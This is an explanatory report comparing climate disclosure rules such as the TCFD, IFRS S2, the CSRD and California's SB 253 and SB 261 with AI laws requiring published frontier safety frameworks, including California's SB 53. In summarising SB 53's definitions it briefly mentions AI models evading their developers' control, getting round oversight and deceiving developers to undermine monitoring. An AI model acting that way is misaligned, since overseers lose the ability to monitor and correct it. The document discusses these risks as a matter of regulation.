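# Climate and ESG Disclosure Rules as Evidence on Laws That Require Published AI Safety Frameworks

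## What climate disclosure rules and AI framework laws require companies to publish

Climate disclosure rules are laws, listing rules and reporting standards under which companies publish how climate change could affect their business, how they manage that risk and, in many cases, how much greenhouse gas they emit. AI framework laws apply the same method to artificial intelligence. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. All three require the largest developers of the most capable AI models to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

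These rules mostly do not limit the risk itself. A cement maker that reports its emissions in full may go on emitting, and an AI developer decides for itself how dangerous a model must look before extra safeguards apply. The rules are meant to change companies' behavior through publication, so the question in both fields is whether a company manages a risk differently when a law makes it describe how it does so. California's AI law took effect only in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start in 2027. Climate reporting goes back to 2017 and earlier, long enough for researchers to have compared companies before and after a rule.

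### Changed practice and greenwashing

A disclosure rule has a real effect when a company does something it would not have done without the rule. For example, a company might replace a kiln, sell a coal mine, or turn down a factory site on a flood plain. An AI developer might delay a release because a test crossed a danger threshold, or pay for better protection of its model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy of the model. The comparison with what would have happened anyway matters because emissions also fall when gas becomes cheaper than coal, and developers ran safety tests before any law covered them.

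Changes inside the management process are harder to judge. A company may set up a climate committee because the reporting form has a question about one. Practice has changed if the committee later blocks an investment, but not if it only meets twice a year to look at slides. Organisation theorists call the second case decoupling, meaning that a company adopts a formal policy while its daily work continues as before. A new committee is therefore weaker evidence than a changed decision, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in emissions.

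Greenwashing means making environmental conduct look better than it is, and companies can do that in at least three ways:

- A false statement misreports a fact. A company announces a 30 per cent cut in emissions that did not happen, or a developer writes that it ran a test that it skipped.
- A selective statement is accurate but leaves out what would spoil the picture. A manufacturer reports lower emissions from its own plants after moving the dirtiest work to a supplier, or a developer publishes reassuring results on biological weapons and omits worrying ones on cyberattacks.
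- An empty statement commits the company to nothing that anyone could check, such as "we integrate climate considerations into our decision-making" or "we apply appropriate safeguards to high-risk models".

A ban on false or misleading statements covers invented figures and sometimes significant omissions. It hardly applies to statements without substance, because they contain nothing untrue.

Quantitative disclosure is a measured figure that companies calculate by a common method, while narrative disclosure is a description in words of how a company governs or manages a risk. One reason to treat them separately is that narratives are easier to leave empty. A company can falsify either kind of disclosure or choose what it covers to look better, but it can also write a narrative that contains almost no information, which is hard to do with an emissions figure. Whether figures change companies'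 conduct more than narratives do is a separate, empirical question.

### The TCFD: four pillars and eleven disclosures

Most climate reporting rules now in use are based on the work of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators then chaired by Mark Carney, set it up in December 2015 after G20 finance ministers asked how the financial sector should take account of climate change. Michael Bloomberg chaired the task force, whose first 29 members came from banks, insurers, asset managers, pension funds, large industrial companies, accounting firms and rating agencies.

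The TCFD was meant to help markets set prices, not to cut emissions. According to its *About* page, investors who lack the right information may misprice assets and misallocate capital. The task force also expected management to change, since wide adoption of its recommendations would make climate risk "a natural part of companies' risk management and strategic planning processes".

The final recommendations came out in June 2017. The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) presents them as applicable to organisations in any sector and any country. The eleven recommended disclosures, listed on the TCFD's website, are grouped under four headings called pillars. A hypothetical cement maker illustrates what a company would disclose under each pillar.

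The two governance disclosures cover the board's oversight of climate risks and opportunities and management's role in assessing and managing them. The cement maker might write that a board committee reviews climate risk every quarter and that the finance director reports to the committee.

Under strategy, a company describes the climate risks and opportunities it has identified over the short, medium and long term, and how they affect its business and financial planning. It also describes how resilient its strategy is under different scenarios, including one in which warming stays at 2°C or below. The cement maker might write that a carbon price of €120 a tonne would make its two oldest kilns unprofitable by 2035.

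Under risk management, a company describes how it identifies, assesses and manages climate risks, and how these processes fit into its overall risk management. For example, it might explain that each plant manager scores flood risk once a year on the same scale the group uses for fire and fraud.

Under metrics and targets, the quantitative pillar, a company discloses the metrics it uses, its greenhouse gas emissions, and its targets and performance against them. The cement maker would report, say, 4.1 million tonnes of direct emissions and a target of 3.3 million by 2030.

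The TCFD's disclosures are mainly narrative. Nine of the eleven open with the word "describe", and only the one on emissions names a quantity that every company can calculate in the same way. The TCFD asked for disclosures on strategy and on metrics and targets only "where such information is material", but it did not attach that condition to governance or risk management. It therefore asked every company for accounts of process, which are the easiest disclosures to write without substance.

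The TCFD based its emissions figure on three categories from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard from two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its kilns and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the value chain, from the suppliers' quarries to the customers' use of the product. For a car maker, Scope 3 includes emissions from the fuel that drivers burn and is far larger than the other two. It is also the least reliable of the three figures, because companies build it largely from estimates about other firms and because the same emissions can count as another company's Scope 1. The TCFD asked companies to disclose Scopes 1 and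 2 and, "if appropriate", Scope 3.

### From voluntary recommendations to IFRS S2 and UK law

The TCFD's recommendations were voluntary at first. By November 2022, it had more than 4,000 supporters in over 100 countries. It disbanded in October 2023, when the Financial Stability Board asked the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards most countries outside the United States use, to take over monitoring companies' climate reports.

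The foundation had by then created an International Sustainability Standards Board, which issued the climate standard IFRS S2 in June 2023. IFRS S2 keeps the four pillars and covers the substance of all eleven disclosures. It is stricter than the TCFD recommendations because companies must report Scope 3 emissions, rather than doing so only "if appropriate", and must add metrics specific to their industry. Like the TCFD recommendations, it is designed for investors, so a company reports how climate could affect its own prospects. The standard binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it.

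The United Kingdom wrote the TCFD's recommendations into its rules before IFRS S2 existed. For financial years starting in January 2021 or later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) required companies with a premium listing in London to state whether they had made disclosures consistent with the TCFD's recommendations, and to explain any they had left out. The FCA's *TCFD Recommendations and Recommended Disclosures*, an entry in its rulebook, defines the term by referring to a figure in the task force's final report, so the listing rule adopted a voluntary text almost word for word. Regulations under the Companies Act followed in April 2022. They cover listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, and private companies with more than 500 employees and more than £500 million in turnover. They follow the four pillars and call for targets and performance indicators, but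 do not themselves require an emissions figure.

### The European directives and double materiality

The European Union's rules came earlier and were broader. Its Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) of 2014 applied to large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, which first reported on the financial year 2017. They had to publish a statement on environmental matters, employees and social matters, human rights, and corruption. For each subject, they had to describe their policies, the outcomes of those policies, the main risks and the relevant performance indicators. A company without a policy could explain why it had none. The directive did not prescribe a common standard or particular indicators, and auditors only had to confirm that the statement existed.

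The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 replaced the older directive. It originally extended the reporting duty in stages from about 11,700 companies to about 50,000, by the European Commission's estimates, though the EU has since cut that number. Unlike its predecessor, the CSRD required companies to follow a detailed set of rules, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), and to have an independent practitioner check their reports, which is called assurance. The directive began with "limited" assurance, in which the practitioner states only that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error.

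The Commission adopted twelve of these standards in July 2023: two general, five environmental, four social and one on business conduct. Together they contain more than a thousand items of information, many of them narrative. The climate standard, ESRS E1, calls for the company's plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy, its energy use, its targets, and its gross emissions in all three scopes.

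Companies first assess which issues they must report, using a test called double materiality. The test considers both how an issue affects the company's finances and how the company affects people and the environment. A company must report an issue that is material in either way. If the cement maker's dust harms the lungs of people living near the plant, the company must report on it even if the harm never affects its finances. Under IFRS S2 or the TCFD, the company could leave out a harm that has no financial effect on it.

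### The SEC rule and California's two climate statutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate rule for listed companies in March 2024 and stayed it the following month, before anyone had reported under it. Its narrative requirements closely followed the TCFD. Companies would have described climate risks with a material impact on their business, the board's oversight, management's role, their processes for managing those risks and any material targets. Only larger listed companies would have had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only where the figures were material, with assurance phased in later. The SEC had proposed Scope 3 reporting in 2022 but left it out of the final rule. Unlike the TCFD, the rule would also have required a note in the audited accounts giving the costs and losses from storms, floods, fires and other severe weather, once they passed one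 per cent of pre-tax profit or of shareholders' equity.

California split the same material between two statutes in 2023. One of them, SB 253, requires US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenues above $1 billion to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026, and their Scope 3 emissions from 2027, all measured by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Companies must obtain limited assurance for Scopes 1 and 2 at first and, from 2030, "reasonable" assurance, which is a positive opinion like the one an auditor gives on financial accounts. Penalties can reach $500,000 a year.

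SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a narrative report every two years on their climate-related financial risk and the measures they have taken to reduce and adapt to it. The report must follow the TCFD or a successor such as IFRS S2, but the statute does not require assurance. The maximum penalty is $50,000 a year, a tenth of the maximum under SB 253, which covers emissions figures. Together, the two laws separate quantitative from narrative disclosure more cleanly than any other regime. Business groups have challenged both in court.

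### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a demanding AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts. The less demanding Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, put the group's report into effect. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to secure safety. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), sets out the reasoning: AI changes too fast for lawmakers to set good rules in advance, so the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the power to check them.

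*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers," which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

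Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as damage.

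A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten matters:

- the use of national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- mitigations
- the review of assessments and mitigations before a model goes into release or extensive internal use
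- third-party assessment
- updates to the framework
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own internal use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight

SB 53 does not dictate what a developer's framework must say on each required topic. The developer picks its own thresholds, and one that makes little use of outside testers can meet the publication duty by describing that approach. But the law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so breaking one is itself a violation. Under the TCFD, by contrast, a company that describes a process and then neglects it is subject only to the general law on misleading investors. SB 53's rule gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Developers may revise their frameworks,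 but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Developers may publish all this in a system card, the technical document they already tend to issue with a model. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

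Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the public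 will see an anonymized, aggregated annual summary.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company over the revenue threshold. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but face no matching civil penalty.

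### New York, Illinois and the European code

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions and its ten framework items nearly verbatim, so the laws differ in wording, deadlines and how compliance is checked.

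New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as finalized in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording gives an enforcer some basis for objecting to an empty statement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can add reporting requirements by regulation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final text dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. California's law does protect employees who report dangers.

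Of the state laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, comes closest to requiring the kind of assurance that climate rules require. It has the same 72-hour deadline and $3 million ceiling as New York's law, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2028, when its framework duty also begins, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted material, may have no financial interest in the developer, and reports on compliance, material deviations and internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor tests whether the developer did what the statute and its own framework require, but has no mandate to judge whether the framework is good enough. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would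 add that judgement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and would suspend state laws on model development for three years.

In Europe, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety and security chapter write a framework, analyse four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation), and use criteria set in advance to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also write a report for each model justifying the decision to release it.

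The European rules have a different audience from California's. Companies send the full framework and the model reports to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. They also report serious incidents to it, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm. They have to publish only summaries, with sensitive parts removed, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. This is closer to supervision by a regulator, with a summary made public, than to disclosure in the TCFD's sense.

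### How the two sets of rules match

The TCFD's pillars and the AI frameworks overlap most in their descriptions of company processes, but they cover risks to different parties. TCFD disclosures cover the risks climate change poses to the company, while SB 53 disclosures cover the risks a company's models pose to others, much like the half of double materiality that covers a company's effects on the world. The AI laws also have no common unit of measurement like a tonne of carbon dioxide. Developers publish test results, but each chooses its own tests and thresholds, so readers cannot compare two companies' results as they can with Scope 1 emissions.

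| TCFD pillar | Nearest element under SB 53 | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: board oversight and management's role | Internal governance practices that ensure the framework's implementation | Close, though SB 53 does not mention the board |
| Strategy: effects on the business, resilience under scenarios | Review of risk assessments before release or extensive internal use | Weak; no duty to report effects on the developer's own business |
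| Risk management: identifying, assessing and managing risks | Capability thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment, weight security, incident response | Close; SB 53 also makes the developer follow what it describes |
| Metrics and targets: emissions by scope, targets and progress | Summaries of assessment results in transparency reports, read against the developer's own thresholds | Loose; no common unit or method |

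## Theories of how publication changes conduct, and why it may not

A published report leads a company to shut a kiln or delay a model release only if somebody reacts to it. Theories of disclosure differ over who that is: investors and customers, the company's own managers, its competitors, the courts, or the officials who write the next set of rules. Each of these five channels depends on different conditions, so a rule may work through one and fail through the rest.

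### Five channels from publication to conduct

The TCFD relied mainly on investors to change companies' conduct. Suppose a cement maker reports that a carbon price would make its oldest kilns unprofitable. Investors compare it with other cement makers, decide the shares are worth less than they thought, and sell them or vote against the directors. Raising money becomes more expensive, which gives managers a reason to close the kilns. This works only if investors can turn the report into an estimate of future profit and managers care about the share price.

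The harm must also matter to investors. *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures* (Armour, Enriques and Wetzer, 2021) points out that a company protecting its plants against floods keeps the benefit, while its emissions mostly harm other people and cost it nothing until governments tax them. Investors who want only returns will press for flood defences and ignore the emissions. The exceptions may be index funds, whose other holdings suffer from one company's emissions, and funds whose clients will accept lower returns for a cleaner portfolio.

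Customers can apply similar pressure if the information reaches them when they are choosing what to buy. Since 1997 Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) cites research in which high-graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell. The health result has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that admissions fell just as much after a large regional salmonella outbreak in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

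Having to measure something can change how a company behaves even if nobody outside reads the results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a Massachusetts law under which heavy users of toxic chemicals must trace their use through each plant and plan how to reduce it. The plans stay confidential and companies need not carry them out, yet about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified. However, a facility could report this after completing only a few projects, and toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many New England states without such a law. Measurement changes conduct in this way only if managers find a problem they did not know about and would gain by fixing. A manager who discovers that a leaking steam pipe wastes €300,000 a year will repair it, but is unlikely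 to spend €40 million on a new kiln because of an emissions figure alone.

Companies can be compared with their peers only if they report a common measure. If a cement maker emits 800 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement and its rivals emit 650, its engineers can ask what the rivals do differently, and embarrassment may lead its directors to pay for changes. Two accounts of board oversight can't be ranked this way. The choice of measure also affects what companies try to improve. When US factories had to report toxic releases in pounds, journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, and Fung and colleagues note that this encouraged managers to reduce the weight of releases rather than the risk to health.

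Legal liability exposes a company to penalties when its conduct doesn't match its published statements. A company that fears a lawsuit over a claim can make the claim true, withdraw it, or reword it so that nobody can prove it false. Liability therefore changes conduct only if the law compels specific statements, someone can detect a false one, and the penalty exceeds the gain from making it. In 2019 New York State lost a case against Exxon Mobil over the company's statements about climate planning because the state had not shown that the alleged misstatements were material to investors. Fear of liability can also suppress information. Fung and colleagues found that hospital managers who worried about lawsuits had strong reasons not to report medical errors.

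Regulators can learn from disclosures that the public ignores. The American data on toxic releases had no apparent effect on house prices, and most home buyers and job seekers never used them, but legislators and environmental officials drew on them to write stricter rules. From 1975 US banks also had to publish where they made home loans, and later the race and income of borrowers. The figures showed that discrimination was common, helped to bring about tougher regulation, and now inform decisions on bank mergers. Disclosure works this way only if officials can add up the data across companies and the government is willing to act on them, and the process can take a decade.

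### The unravelling argument

Companies might publish without any law if investors reward openness. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that investors treat silence as bad news, which pushes one company after another to publish until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing.

Suppose five cement makers are each worth €100 million before climate losses. Company A expects to lose €10 million, B 20, C 30, D 40 and E 50, so their true values range from €90 million to €50 million. Each company knows its own loss and can prove it. Investors know the five values but not which company has which, so they value every silent company at the average true value of the companies still silent.

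| Companies still silent | Price of a silent company (€ million) | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 70 | A (worth 90) and B (worth 80) |
| C, D, E | 60 | C (worth 70) |
| D, E | 55 | D (worth 60) |
| E | 50 | Nobody, since investors have worked out E's value |

The result holds only if the figures can be checked. Otherwise, E can announce a loss of 10 million as easily as A can, so all five companies make the same announcement, investors disregard it, and every company sells for 70 again.

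It also depends on investors knowing that a silent company has something to hide. Suppose there are ten cement makers, two of each type, and only one of each pair has calculated its climate losses. The five that haven't are silent because they have nothing to publish, and they are worth 70 million on average. If the informed D and E also stay silent, investors face seven silent companies worth 460 million in total, or about 66 million each. The informed C still gains by publishing, but D and E do better by staying silent, so the process stops.

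Publishing may also be costly, for instance because it shows competitors a company's plans. If publishing costs each of the original five companies 12 million, A and B still publish, but C, D and E do not. C would end up with 58 million if it published and gets 60 million if it does not.

Armour and colleagues think climate risk meets both conditions for silence, since investors cannot tell what a company knows and disclosure can help its rivals. They cite some evidence from Britain, which in 2013 began requiring listed companies to report their emissions. Investors then demanded higher returns from first-time reporters whose emissions proved much higher than outsiders had estimated, which suggests these companies had benefited from silence.

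A mandate can make companies disclose, but it does not make their claims checkable. If the law requires a page on how the board oversees climate risk, all five companies can write much the same page, and investors will again price each company at 70.

### What TCFD-style reports leave out

Armour and colleagues identify several gaps in TCFD-style reports and argue that, even when companies follow the recommendations, the reports do not give investors what they need to price climate risk.

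The TCFD did not ask companies for a list of their assets. Satellite data can show that a factory stands on a flood plain, but the owner on the register is often a subsidiary, so an investor cannot tell which parent company would bear the loss from a flood. The TCFD also let companies devise their own climate scenarios. One cement maker might test itself against a carbon price of €40 and another against €120, so their results cannot be compared, and each can choose a scenario that makes it look resilient. In 2020 only about one in fifteen companies surveyed used scenarios to test their strategy, and fewer published the results. Targets were also ambiguous, because a company could present an aspiration as a commitment without a plan or interim milestones.

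Armour and colleagues propose asset-level data, scenarios set by a public authority, compulsory Scope 3 figures for the largest emitters, and detailed plans behind any net-zero pledge. IFRS S2 and the ESRS have since adopted some of these proposals, notably Scope 3 reporting. More data would not remove all the uncertainty, since, as Armour and colleagues stress, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many climate outcomes. Still, if TCFD reports turn out not to influence investors, the reason may be what the reports contain rather than investor indifference.

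### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues describe the whole chain as an "action cycle" of six steps. A government creates a disclosure rule, and companies publish new information. Users notice and understand it, then act differently because of it. Companies notice this change and work out the reason, then change what they do.

The cycle stops if any step fails. Users have to find the information valuable, receive it when and where they make decisions, and understand it. Companies can also misread how users respond. A cereal maker whose sales fall may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers are reacting to the sugar content on the label. Even a completed cycle may not achieve the policy's purpose, so Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects from policies that are effective. For example, if nutrition labels lead shoppers to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated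 fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

They rated eight American disclosure systems. They judged corporate financial reporting, restaurant grades and mortgage data highly effective. Nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and workplace chemical warnings were moderately effective, and rules on medical errors and advance notice of plant closures were ineffective. The ratings are judgements based on studies of uneven quality, and the restaurant result now looks weaker. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined a larger set of eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and concluded that disclosure policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

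On this account, an emissions figure in the database a fund manager uses to pick shares has a better chance of changing a company's conduct than a governance statement deep in an annual report. The cycle starts with users, but companies sometimes act before users do. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts almost a year before the first toxic-release data came out. A study that measures changes only from the date of publication would miss that response.

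### Making companies plan for their own risks

Coglianese and Lazer offer a reason to require companies to describe their processes even if few outsiders read the descriptions. Prescribing equipment suits industries where companies work alike, and setting a limit on harm suits harms that are easy to measure. Where companies differ widely and the harm is hard to measure, as with food poisoning or chemical explosions, the regulator can instead make each company analyse its own hazards and plan for them. They call this management-based regulation and count disclosure rules as a basic form of it when the aim is to make managers pay attention.

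By this reasoning, the case for narrative rules is stronger for risks that a government cannot calculate. A government can calculate a company's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, so it could limit or tax them directly. It cannot do the same for a plant's exposure to floods or for the rare catastrophes that AI framework laws cover.

Whether a duty to plan is enough depends on what the planning reveals. Suppose a hazard study costs $150,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a saving of $1 million. The expected saving is only $100,000, so the company skips the study. A duty to plan requires the company to do the study, and if it finds the saving, it will act without further pressure. But the study may instead reveal a measure that would cost the company $2 million and benefit only its neighbours. Then the government also has to enforce the plan, and a company that expects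 enforcement has a reason to leave expensive hazards out of it. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases need both a duty to plan and a duty to carry out the plan.

The food safety evidence is mixed. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet salmonella in the department's samples had fallen by 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, since the planning rule began. The comparison has no control group, so other causes may explain the fall. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash doubt that such strategies are reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

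### Decoupling, symbolic compliance and unread disclosures

Coglianese and Lazer concede that companies may "simply go through the motions", which some sociologists regard as the normal result. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures largely because outsiders expect them, and that such structures often interfere with the work. Organisations cope by separating the structures from the work, which is called decoupling, and by not checking too closely how far the two differ. The members of a climate committee may sincerely believe in it even when it is decoupled from the company's work.

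Lauren Edelman extended the idea to law. In a 1992 study of American employers, she argued that civil rights law left compliance largely undefined, so employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Symbolic compliance can thus change the law. Applied to climate reports, the theory implies that regulators will come to check that a company describes its risk process and stop asking what the process has changed.

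Formal structures do sometimes change conduct, however. Fung and colleagues observe that environmental and safety officers can use a disclosure rule to win support for improvements they had urged without success. Even a committee set up for show may have an effect if its chair is determined.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and readers must find, understand and use it while many other disclosures compete for their time. Lawmakers keep mandating disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people. The argument is strongest for the book's main cases, such as patients and borrowers facing unfamiliar decisions. Climate reports, by contrast, go largely to professional analysts,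 and disclosure rules can also change conduct through internal measurement and liability, which don't require many readers.

### Predictions that evidence can test

A fall in emissions after a disclosure rule would fit almost any theory of how publication improves conduct. To tell these theories apart, researchers need to know which companies changed, when, and who was monitoring them.

One way to test these theories is to compare the effects of disclosing emissions figures with those of disclosing narrative accounts of governance. Unravelling and peer comparison both depend on claims that readers can check and compare, so under those theories figures should change conduct more than narratives. Under management-based regulation, either could change conduct, since describing a risk process honestly can expose its gaps. If narrative rules changed conduct as much as emissions rules did, the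 cause would more likely be something inside the company than pressure from investors or rivals.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Listed companies change more than similar private ones, most of all when their figures are worse than investors expected | Private companies under the same rule change just as much |
| Internal measurement | Companies that had never measured change most, even if their reports stay confidential | Companies that already measured privately change just as much once they must publish |
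| Peer comparison | High emitters move towards the industry average faster than high emitters outside the rule | The gap narrows equally fast without the rule |
| Liability | Stronger enforcement brings conduct closer to published claims | Stronger enforcement only makes the claims vaguer |
| Learning by regulators | Little changes at first, and later rules draw on the data | Years of data leave the rules as they were |
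| Management-based regulation | Cheap improvements follow planning, and costly ones follow only where someone enforces the plan | Companies that plan adopt no more improvements than those that do not |
| Decoupling and symbolic compliance | Policies and committees multiply while emissions and investment match those of companies outside the rule | Companies that add committees also change their investments more than similar companies do |
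| Failure of mandated disclosure | Few people use the reports, and longer reports do not change decisions | Investors or customers change their decisions when a report appears |

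## Natural experiments on mandatory emissions figures

When a law covers some companies but not similar ones, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare the two groups. The United States created one in 2012, when its environmental regulator began publishing each factory's emissions. Britain created another in 2013 by requiring listed companies to publish their emissions. Most studies of these rules find that covered companies' emissions fell by 7 to 16 per cent compared with emissions elsewhere. The benefit to the climate is less certain, because the British cuts may have faded and some emissions seem to have moved to plants and suppliers outside the rules.

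### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 88 at companies under a new rule and from 100 to 96 at similar companies outside it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 4-point fall at companies outside the rule from the 12-point fall at companies under it and attributes the remaining 8 points to the rule, whereas a before-and-after comparison would attribute all 12.

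| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the rule | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Comparison companies | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| Estimated effect | | | −8 |

Most emissions studies use logarithms and report a percentage. Here the covered companies end at 88 instead of the 96 implied by the comparison, a cut of about 8.3 per cent. The researchers also adjust for differences such as company size and industry.

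The estimate is right only if the covered companies' emissions would also have fallen by 4 points without the rule. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether the two groups' emissions moved in parallel in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. If the government also raised a carbon tax in the year the rule began, and only the covered companies paid it, the estimate would wrongly include the tax's effect.

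An estimated cut of 8 points also doesn't mean that emissions fell. The estimate would be the same if the covered companies' emissions rose from 100 to 104 while other companies' emissions rose from 100 to 112.

### The UK's 2013 mandate

The British rule applied to financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. It covered UK-incorporated companies listed on the London Stock Exchange's main market, on an exchange elsewhere in the European Economic Area, or on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. These companies had to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in the annual directors' report, with a ratio of emissions to a measure of activity such as sales. Reporting Scope 3 emissions remained voluntary.

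*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) studied the rule with unusually reliable data. Large industrial plants in the EU's emissions trading system need an allowance for each tonne they emit, so independent verifiers check their emissions figures, and a public register lists the figures for each plant. The researchers traced 729 plants to their owners and followed the plants from 2009 to 2018. They compared 24 British listed companies with about 100 listed companies in eleven other EU countries.

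The British companies cut their Scope 1 emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Emissions also fell by about 10 per cent relative to sales, so the companies were not simply producing less. Gross margins did not change significantly after controls for other differences between the companies, and neither did capital spending, which suggests that the companies mostly found cheap ways to cut emissions.

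The rule had this effect although it revealed little new information. Anyone willing to match plants to owners could already have added up a company's Scope 1 emissions from the register. More than two-thirds of the British companies were also taking part in surveys by CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' climate data. But the rule put each company's total in its annual report, where investors and journalists could find it easily.

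The effect lasted only about two years, however. When Downar and colleagues estimated it year by year, the British companies' emissions dropped as soon as the rule began, but the gap between the two groups later closed. Either the British companies did not sustain their cuts or the others caught up. If the others caught up, the rule only brought forward cuts that would have come anyway.

The estimate also needs caution because it rests on only 24 British companies, whose emissions may not have moved in parallel with those of the comparison companies more than three years before the rule. When the researchers started the comparison later, the estimated cut ranged from about 5 to 10 per cent.

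Carbon pricing changed in the same year. Britain began charging electricity generators an extra carbon price in 2013, so the researchers left out power plants. The EU's trading system also entered a new phase, but the change applied to both groups. Nearly all industrial emissions also came from sectors that kept their free allowances.

The 2013 regulations also required listed companies to describe their strategy, business model and environmental policies. The British case therefore does not isolate the effect of disclosing emissions figures, and Downar and colleagues acknowledge that the other reporting duties may have influenced emissions.

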